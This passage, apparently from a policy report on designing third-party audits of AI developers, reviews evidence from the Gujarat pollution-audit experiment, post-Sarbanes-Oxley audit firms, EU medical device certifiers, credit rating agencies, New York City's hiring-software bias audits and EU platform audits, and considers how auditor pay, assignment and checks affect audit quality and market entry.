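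The right to leave had almost no effect by itself. This fits the payoffs, because a free-rider who pays no fine never earns less than 0 and so gains nothing by leaving. With a fine, a player earns more by leaving than by free-riding in a full group if at most one other player cooperates. The students who had cooperated least in the introductory rounds left most often. Their counterparts in an audit scheme would be the developers that most need an audit.

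The 45% in the table understates how much the option to leave reduced cooperation under fines. The players' earnings imply that this figure excludes everyone who sat out the round. If we include them, about 38% of all choices were cooperative, compared with 55% when nobody could leave. Under rewards, the figure hardly changes, at 48%.

The experiment used different penalties from Sasaki's, and its result looks like the opposite of his, in which a right to leave helps penalties most. Under his scheme, in a group of six, an institution with a budget of 5 per head would fine a lone free-rider 30 units, which is enough to protect cooperation once it exists. In the experiment, a lone free-rider paid 5. Bravo and Squazzoni acknowledge that their fixed incentives may explain the difference.

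They think rewards worked better when players could leave because players expected only well-intentioned people to stay in a voluntary game that rewarded cooperation, but the experiment didn't measure those expectations. It also tested each set of rules on a single pool of 24 students, who kept meeting one another. A few early free-riders could have discouraged everyone else in their pool, so the results are closer to one observation per set of rules than to 24. Cooperation was still falling in all six pools when the game ended.

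### Letting players choose their institution

The students could leave the game, but they had no say in whether an institution existed. Bravo and Squazzoni describe an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which players could pay a fixed cost to set up an organisation that enforced cooperation. Many groups did so and earned more as a result, but others failed. The outcome depended on the size of the group, the return on cooperation and whether players thought the organisation was fair.

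In another experiment, by Walker and colleagues, players who shared a common resource could vote for a binding rule on how to divide it. Voting made their use of the resource much more efficient. Surprisingly, groups that required a unanimous vote did better than groups that decided by majority.

The second result offers some support for the conditional pledges described earlier, if they take effect only when everyone signs. However, neither experiment included an inspector who had to decide whether to take the job.

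### An audit market that sold false reports

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, its High Court required heavily polluting plants to have a private firm audit them every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The scheme had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which the regulator could withdraw for false reporting. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

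Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these rules had not prevented cheating. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around $800. Many auditors apparently made up the difference by skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers sent engineers to repeat the auditors' readings at the same plants. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors reported readings just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention, for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the limit.

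Earlier sections predicted this kind of market when clients can choose a lenient auditor. The threat of losing a certificate made little difference because the regulator rarely checked the auditors' work.

### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers judged to be subject to the audit rule. In 2009, they chose about half of them at random for a new system, which lasted two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

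- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund instead of a negotiated price from the plant.
- **Repeat checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

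The new system cut false passes by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. But auditors still reported 39% of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

Plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely plants' readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, describes the result in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the economists' paper found no clear change in air pollution.

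The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, and they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where a penalty was likely.

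The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are genuine, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

### Which change made the difference

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of paying auditors from a common pool, because the researchers introduced the first three changes together. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

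Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the new one. The new system therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than only attracting more honest auditors. The extra income cannot explain the result by itself either, since a firm could have spent it on better work for all its clients.

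Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. When this pay began, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no matching rise under the old one. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it relies on timing, and something else could have changed at the same time. The other changes had an effect even without this pay, since auditors were already reporting more pollution under the new system from the beginning of the first year.

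There is also tentative evidence that repeat checks make auditors more accurate. Late in the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants still under the old system. Auditors whose work at these plants had recently been rechecked became more accurate, presumably because they realised their work could be checked.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much random assignment or the flat fee contributed, but they give reasons why random assignment, the fee and the checks each need the others. A higher fee without checks would let auditors keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. Checks would be a weak incentive if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

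### Why paying for accuracy differs from a bounty

Gujarat's auditors earned their bonus by reporting readings close to the engineers' results, whether the plant passed or failed. An auditor could still earn the full amount if all their clients became clean. The scheme therefore avoids the main flaw of bounties and resembles a vigilant incentive.

However, the $350 gap in second-year fees between the top half and the bottom quarter was too small to make honest work the better choice for an average auditor. The researchers estimated that real measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than invented ones. After that extra cost, an honest auditor in the top half would keep $530 of its $1,050 fee, while one that invented every reading and landed in the bottom quarter would keep $700.

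Auditors probably also feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme, and some may have cared about doing the job properly. The bonus could also have encouraged honest reporting among auditors who took the measurements anyway, because they had to do nothing extra to report honestly.

A payment meant to keep auditors vigilant has to be much larger if the government discovers only a few of the problems they miss. Gujarat instead based each auditor's fee for every audit on a sample of its readings, so an auditor that cheated routinely risked a pay cut on all its work.

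This works best when each auditor has many clients. Suppose that every audit has a 20% chance of a repeat check. The chance that an auditor faces at least one check in a year is then:

| Audits per year | Chance of at least one repeat check |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 15 | 96% |

In the earlier market of six frontier developers, each of three auditors did eight audits a year. The government would have to repeat about a third of those audits to reach the 96% in the last row. It would then be judging most auditors on two or three results, which could reflect bad luck more than poor work.

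A repeat check also needs an agreed way to measure the truth. Two laboratories can measure the same chemical in a plant's wastewater, but two careful teams testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour may use different methods and reach different conclusions. Duflo and colleagues compare their checks to a theoretical scheme in which the regulator secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. The planted flaws suggested earlier for AI audits would serve the same purpose without a second full audit.

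### Taking part in Gujarat

The researchers invited every certified auditor to join the new system, and in both years more auditors wanted to join than were needed for the plants. This is the experiment's main evidence on auditors' participation, and it suggests that a fee of almost twice the market price is enough to attract them.

The calculation above makes it more puzzling, because the fee rose by $420 but honest work cost $520 more than invented readings. An average auditor would therefore have earned about $100 less per plant by working honestly under the new system than by cheating under the old one. Auditors with time to spare may still have wanted the extra work, because otherwise they would have had no audit to do. In the first year, they might also have expected to collect the higher fee without doing all the measurements.

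The volunteers already had certificates, staff and clients. They did not have to decide whether to leave another career, or whether to build tools with no other use. The experiment therefore doesn't show what fee would attract a new audit firm, or whether that firm would be any good.

Central assignment could make entry easier for newcomers, because it gives them work before they have a reputation. The researchers assigned plants to audit firms in proportion to their capacity, so a new firm could have expected its share from the first year. But a flat fee takes away what good firms could earn from a reputation for accuracy. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors charged higher prices even in Gujarat's old market. Paying auditors for accuracy can replace some of that lost reward.

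Under both systems, some plants filed no audit. About 30% failed to file in a typical year, although the law required an audit and the new system paid for it with money raised for the study. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked a penalty. Making audits free did not clearly increase filing.

Non-filing can also distort evaluations of an audit scheme. The researchers measured pollution at plants whether or not they had filed audits. When they looked only at plants that had filed, the reduction in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically clear. They think some of the dirtiest plants under the old system avoided filing. A government that studied only audited AI developers could similarly misjudge a scheme's effect.

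### What lasted after the experiment

Gujarat's regulator approved the new design in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, after the High Court agreed. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and a second check of their work.

The regulator carried out only part of this. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that software now assigned auditors at random and that plants paid a fixed fee. But the regulator had not introduced repeat visits, and its officials read the audit reports instead. A former official said that the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggested that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain the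 delay.

The regulator therefore kept the parts that software could run and left out the repeat visits, which needed engineers in the field every year. Without those visits, it couldn't measure auditors' accuracy, so it couldn't base their pay on it. By the researchers' reasoning, auditors who are randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee have little reason to take real measurements if nobody checks them.

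Later evidence on the quality of audits is limited but not encouraging. India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the national audit office, reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 on power stations, refineries, textile plants and other sites. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that only six included an estimate of the plant's total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings in the reports did not match readings from the regulator's inspections or from automatic monitors. The regulator had not raised the missing estimates with the auditors.

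These findings don't show that auditors had gone back to inventing results, because pollution varies from day to day and the review had no comparison group. But the same chapter describes a regulator with growing duties and too few staff. The state abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018, and 105 of the remaining 513 were vacant in March 2021. A regulator in this position would discover little of what auditors missed.

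Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's system but did not adopt it, partly because they had no existing auditors to assign. But the design spread further in August 2025, when India's environment ministry issued national audit rules. The rules create a registered profession of environmental auditors and assign them to firms at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). A designated agency will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

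### Using Gujarat's design for AI audits

Random assignment would stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, and a central fund would stop it from withholding payment after a bad report. Both are feasible with only a few auditors, but yearly rotation may not be. An auditor has to learn how a developer's systems work, and would lose much of that knowledge by moving on after a year. For complex work like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods. The developer would then have more time to win over its auditor, so repeat checks would matter more.

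The fee also has to cover the cost of the work. The researchers in Gujarat could estimate that cost from laboratory price lists. No such lists exist for AI audits, and a fee that is adequate this year may be too low once new models need longer tests. If the central fund doesn't raise the fee, auditors will leave or cut back on testing, as they did in Gujarat's old market.

### An experiment on entry and compliance together

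Neither experiment varied what auditors could earn before they entered the market. A better test would start by advertising audit work to teams that have never done any, such as security firms and university groups. It would divide regions or industries into three groups at random:

| Group | Advertised fee | Fee actually paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Low |
| B | Low | High |
| C | High | High |

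Teams in group B would learn of the increase only after signing up. Comparing A with C would show how many more teams a higher fee attracts. Since teams in B and C would be paid the same, any difference in the quality of their audits would come from who entered. A and B would have similar teams, so a difference in audit quality between them would show how pay affects effort.

The organisers would assign the teams to firms at random, plant flaws to measure how many each team finds, and inspect a sample of all firms, including those that stayed out of the scheme. To also test the bounty result, they could pay teams for violations found in half of each group's markets and for accuracy in the other half.

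There are too few frontier developers for such a trial. It would be more practical with companies that use AI to screen job applicants or decide on loans, because there may be hundreds of these firms and many separate markets. Even there, the surprise increase would work only once, because later entrants would expect it.

A laboratory version could test the models' thresholds at much lower cost. Players acting as auditors would first choose between auditing and a fixed wage, and those who chose auditing would decide whether to buy good tools. Players acting as developers would then see the auditors' choices and decide whether to develop safely. With an outside option of 0.5, for example, auditors should stay out at a vigilant payment of 1.2 and enter with good tools at a payment of 2. Because players in a session influence one another, each session would count as one observation, and the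 experiment would need many small sessions instead of one large one.

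## How auditors entered and left other regulated markets

Three markets larger than Gujarat's show which firms enter and leave when the rules change: American company audits after 2002, medical device certification in the European Union since 2017, and credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. In all three, the client pays a private firm whose work is supposed to protect other people.

| | American company audits | EU device certification | Credit rating |
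|---|---|---|---|
| Why clients buy | Listed companies must have an audit | Medium- and high-risk devices need a certificate | Many investors may hold only highly rated bonds |
| What else the auditor could do | Audit private companies | Certify products and factories under other rules | Sell analysis and other services to investors |
| Penalty for poor work | Bad inspection reports, fines, loss of registration | Loss of official designation | Mainly loss of reputation |

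### Small auditors after Sarbanes-Oxley

American audit firms mostly reviewed one another's work until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The act created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

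Auditors warned Congress that the new rules would drive many local and regional firms out of auditing listed companies. *Local and Regional Audit Firms and the Market for SEC Audits* identified 47 such firms that announced in 2002 and 2003 that they were giving up all these audits. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found a much larger total of more than 600 exits among auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients.

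The firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed. They had more often avoided peer review or broken the new regulator's rules, and the reviews and inspections they did undergo found more serious problems. Their former clients' new auditors were also more likely to warn that a company might not survive. DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved audits by giving weak auditors a reason to leave.

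Part of this evidence can be read another way, because some firms may have broken the new rules after deciding to leave, when they had little reason to follow them. Fargher, Jiang and Yu report in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* that the exits took place between 2002 and 2004, while inspections began only in 2003. Some firms must therefore have left because they expected inspections.

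The cost of inspections could also have driven out good firms. A levy on listed companies and securities brokers funds most of the regulator's budget, but each audit firm pays to prepare for inspections and fix the problems inspectors find. Suppose this costs a firm $100,000 a year, and each listed client brings in $20,000 more than the firm could earn by auditing private companies. However well it audits, a firm with three listed clients would lose $40,000 a year by staying in the market, while one with thirty would gain $500,000.

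The exits had little effect on the top of the market, where four firms still audit nearly all of the largest American companies. There were five until Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002. Most of its partners and staff quickly found work with competitors, and Grant Thornton, a smaller firm, hired 60 partners and about 500 staff. The penalty that destroyed the firm did much less harm to its people because experienced auditors were scarce. AI auditors are scarcer still, so the threat of closing an AI audit firm may not worry its staff much either.

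### The shortage of medical device certifiers

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies, most of them private, check medium- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The EU tightened the system after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that its notified body had not approved. A 2017 regulation required stronger clinical evidence and made every notified body apply for a new designation.

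The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) found that designating a certifier took 1,041 days on average. The regulation entered into force in May 2017 and was originally due to apply from May 2020, about 1,096 days later. A certifier whose designation took the average time therefore had to apply within the first two months to be ready. One of the slowest steps was checking on site that the certifier had corrected its faults, which took a median of 245 days.

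Team-NB (2026), the certifiers' association, gives the number of designated bodies in each year, along with its own members' running totals of applications and certificates:

| Year | Designated bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
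| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

The EU first delayed its Medical Device Regulation by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023, with too few certifiers to meet demand, it gave devices already on the market until December 2027 or December 2028 to comply, depending on their risk. AI auditors deciding whether to invest before a mandate takes effect have reason to fear similar delays.

Most of the old certifiers eventually returned. Of the 51 bodies designated by October 2025, only six had not been designated under the previous rules. The European Commission considers their capacity comparable to what it was before. Existing certifiers could earn income by monitoring their old certificates while they waited, but newcomers had no such income, which may explain why so few entered.

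Certification is still slow. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), 62% of the certifiers that had issued certificates for manufacturers' quality systems said they usually took 13 to 18 months. When the certificate also covered a device, 31% took 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers cause about half the delay, and only 14 of 52 certifiers said most applications arrived complete. Lack of staff or other resources at the certifier now accounts for only about 6% of the reasons for refusing applications.

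Fees have risen significantly, according to the European Commission. Certifiers charge an average of about €49,000 for a recent quality-system certificate and €23,000 a year to maintain it. Manufacturers put the full cost of obtaining such a certificate at about €883,000, including their own staff and paperwork. The fee and the full cost come from different surveys, and only 56 manufacturers answered, but the fee appears to be around 6% of the total. Raising it by half to attract more certifiers would add less than 3% to that total.

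The other 94% may affect manufacturers' willingness to take part. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules.

It is unclear whether the new rules improved certification. The European Commission knows of no major safety crisis since they took effect, but it found that national authorities supervise certifiers unevenly and that certifiers still interpret the requirements differently. It has no measure of whether the certifiers that didn't return were the weaker ones.

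The shortage has since turned into a surplus. The Commission proposed simpler rules in December 2025, and Team-NB says that manufacturers are holding back applications until legislators vote on them. Its members received about a fifth fewer new applications in 2025 than in 2024, and applications for devices that use AI fell by half. They cut their assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, and some may close. The association has an interest in demanding a quick decision, but the Austrian National Public Health Institute also found almost no growth in total applications between June 2025 and February 2026. That figure is less reliable because some certifiers changed how they count applications. A new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training, so the shortage could return if demand recovers quickly.

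### Rating agencies and a third competitor

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s, as photocopying made them easy to share, agencies switched to charging the companies that issue bonds. In 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, or about $212,000 for a $500 million bond. A company wants a high rating, accurate or not, because it lowers the cost of borrowing.

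Many officials thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this by studying Fitch's growth into a serious rival of Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two older agencies' ratings under strong and weak competition.

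Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share, and those ratings were less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one comparison, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe when Fitch's share was small, but 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was large.

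Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency has a reason to refuse a client's wishes if its reputation will bring in profitable business later. A new rival reduces those profits, as a third auditor did in the earlier example of six AI developers. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because agencies give many bonds their first rating ten or even twenty years before the bonds fall due.

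Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as elsewhere, which suggests that Fitch's growth wasn't concentrated where defaults were hard to predict. Its growth was also unrelated to how much an industry borrowed or how profitable it was. These checks make the result more convincing, though they can't rule out every other difference between industries.

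Shopping around for a lenient agency can't explain the result either, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. Shopping was easier with securities built from mortgages and other loans, because the agencies needed private information that the issuer could withhold. Those ratings drew much of the blame for the 2008 crisis, but the study doesn't cover them. An AI developer that controls access to an unreleased model can also withhold information from auditors.

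Competition doesn't always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance company ratings, which became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. They also cite research that found competition had good effects among stock analysts. Analysts' income comes indirectly from investors, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Errors in audits of an AI system's risk of causing rare disasters appear more slowly, as errors in bond ratings do.

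### Poor auditors, all auditors or neither

Sarbanes-Oxley seems to have removed mainly poor auditors. This fits the extended version of Bova and colleagues' model, in which weak teams leave if they can earn more elsewhere and the government discovers most of what they miss. Small American auditors could go back to auditing private companies, where the new regulator didn't inspect their work. The heavy new penalties did not empty the market as feared, because better auditors stayed.

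The European regulation at first kept out nearly all certifiers, good and bad, and then let most back in. This is closer to the model's prediction that nobody enters when the payment doesn't cover an auditor's costs and outside option, although here the main obstacle was the time needed for approval. European certifiers had to pass a full examination before they could issue any certificates under the new rules, whereas American audit firms only had to register before they could continue, and inspectors examined their work later. A government could similarly grant AI auditors provisional licences and inspect their first few audits closely, at the risk of accepting some bad audits in the meantime.

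Before 2008, nothing forced poor rating agencies out of the market. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to about $2.3 billion in 2007, and rules that relied on ratings sustained demand. This fits the prediction that low-quality work is profitable when clients choose the auditor and few people discover its mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of tighter rules, because the change in this market was in the number of competitors.

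The comparison with frontier AI has limits. When more than 600 small auditors left the US market, their clients could find others, but if frontier AI had only three auditors and one left, there might be nobody to take over its work. One developer delaying an audit could also hurt an auditor as badly as the recent fall in applications has hurt Europe's device certifiers.

Inspectors of company audits could also check the work against established accounting and auditing standards. European device certifiers have technical standards and more than 100 official guidance documents but still disagree about what the rules require. Certifiers under the EU's AI Act will have less experience to draw on. If inspectors of AI auditors disagree about what a good test is, stricter inspections may drive out not only careless auditors but also careful ones who use unfamiliar methods.

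## What AI audits carried out so far show

New York City was the first place to require outside audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

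The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% / 50%, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8, keep using the software and still comply.

### How many employers published an audit

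For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices in late 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
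| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer may have no published audit because it doesn't use such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have published a report that the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law, because they don't know which employers the law covers.

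The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some of the employers without a new report may have stopped using the software.

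### An exemption that employers grant themselves

The law applies only if software replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore reach opposite answers about whether the law applies to them, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge either answer.

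For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 about New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow its definition of these tools.

An employer can therefore declare itself exempt and lose almost nothing, since it keeps both the software and the applicants. In the games with voluntary participation, by contrast, a player who leaves gives up the benefits of taking part.

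The penalties do little to change this. A single violation that lasts all year can cost at most $547,500. If the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected penalty is about $5,500, which an employer would compare with the auditor's fee and the risk of a lawsuit. People who want to sue for discrimination can use a poor published result as evidence, so an employer's lawyers may advise it to keep the audit private. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, which gave the auditors business but did not comply with the law.

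Selective publication could make hiring software look fairer than it is. For example, if half of all audited tools had a ratio below 0.8, and employers published 90% of the good results but only 10% of the bad ones, 10% of published audits would show a ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold.

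Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection weakens this suspicion. In their data, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are closer than they look, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if any of them is below 0.8. Still, many employers evidently publish unfavourable results.

### A small market for auditors

The same discretion shrank the market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors, which published an average of four reports each in 16 months. The two busiest, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, each produced about nine. Unpublished audits would add to these totals, but nobody outside the firms knows how many there were.

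Even the published reports may have taken less work than they seem to. The law lets employers that use the same software pool their data, and several appear to have published results from the same analysis. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas, another audit firm, built to automate much of the process. Automation makes it cheaper to enter the market but probably also lowers audit fees.

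One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues said the first obstacle was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of money. That person and one other said that preparing companies for audits and advising them on AI more widely paid better than helping with the audit alone. Their alternative to audit work was therefore another service to the same clients. Some interviewees refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice, while others saw no conflict between auditing and advising.

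Auditors who wanted to work carefully had trouble getting data. The law binds employers, but software vendors often hold the records, and some resisted sharing them. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

The law doesn't require auditors to have a licence, and the published audits vary greatly in quality. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that tested software on scores from a random-number generator. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. If all of these applicants belonged to whichever group would make a ratio look worst, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants.

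### What the city missed

The New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found the enforcement ineffective. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

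If all 17 are real, the city found about 6% of them. In the model of vigilant incentives, a government that discovered auditors' misses at that rate would have to pay each auditor about 17 times the extra profit the auditor could make by working carelessly instead of carefully.

The 32 companies are not typical, because they came from researchers' lists of employers that had already published an audit. The review therefore can't show how many other employers should have published one. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes how the companies were chosen. They write for DCI, which sells these audits.

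The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better reviews of audits. But it declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, or to study why it received so few complaints. So employers that publish nothing still have little reason to fear being caught.

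### The audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year if the European Commission designates them as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits cover much more than AI, but they include the algorithms that recommend posts, target advertisements and remove illegal content.

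By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services required to be audited had published a report for that year, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The exceptions were the shopping platform Temu and a pornography site.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The other two went to FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* adds that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms.

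The size of the job helps to explain this. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* reports that auditors assessed the first 19 services against 178 obligations. A large firm can assign existing staff to such an audit, while a new firm would have to hire staff before it had a client. Forvis Mazars, a smaller competitor with an interest in the matter, asked the Commission to monitor the market in case it became as concentrated as financial auditing.

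Platforms agree fees with their auditors privately, so the value of this market is hard to estimate. They also pay the Commission a separate supervisory fee, which can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta, TikTok and Google had brought five court cases against the supervisory fees.

### How critical the auditors were

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, so the auditors were not simply approving their clients. Their opinions on individual obligations were much more favourable:

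| Opinion on an individual obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, describes the change as a steady improvement. Platforms may have improved, but auditors may also have become more lenient, and the second year included four new services. Nobody has repeated these audits in the way that engineers in Gujarat could repeat auditors' measurements.

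Albert's main criticism is that auditors checked paperwork. The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights, but it has no settled test for whether they have done enough. Most auditors therefore checked whether a platform had a documented process. For example, when checking the rule that platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it, at least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether a particular feature should have been assessed. Before the first reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms might standardise and dilute the work in this way.

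Auditors also avoided the most contentious questions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO advised auditors that they should often give no opinion on an obligation if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. For this reason, auditors in the first round gave no opinion on how Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress managed major risks. The group argued that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. This resembles the prediction that liability would make auditors avoid the riskiest systems, except that here they kept the clients and declined to judge the contentious obligations.

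FTI ignored the advice. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on a platform's risk management. Among other things, it found that X had not properly assessed its recommendation algorithms. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the matters the Commission was investigating. X was the only platform FTI had audited in the first round, so FTI lost all the business it had won.

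KPMG's comparison shows that this had changed by the second round, when X received no negative opinion on any individual obligation. Its overall opinion was negative, however, because of the number of open investigations. On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second report came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules.

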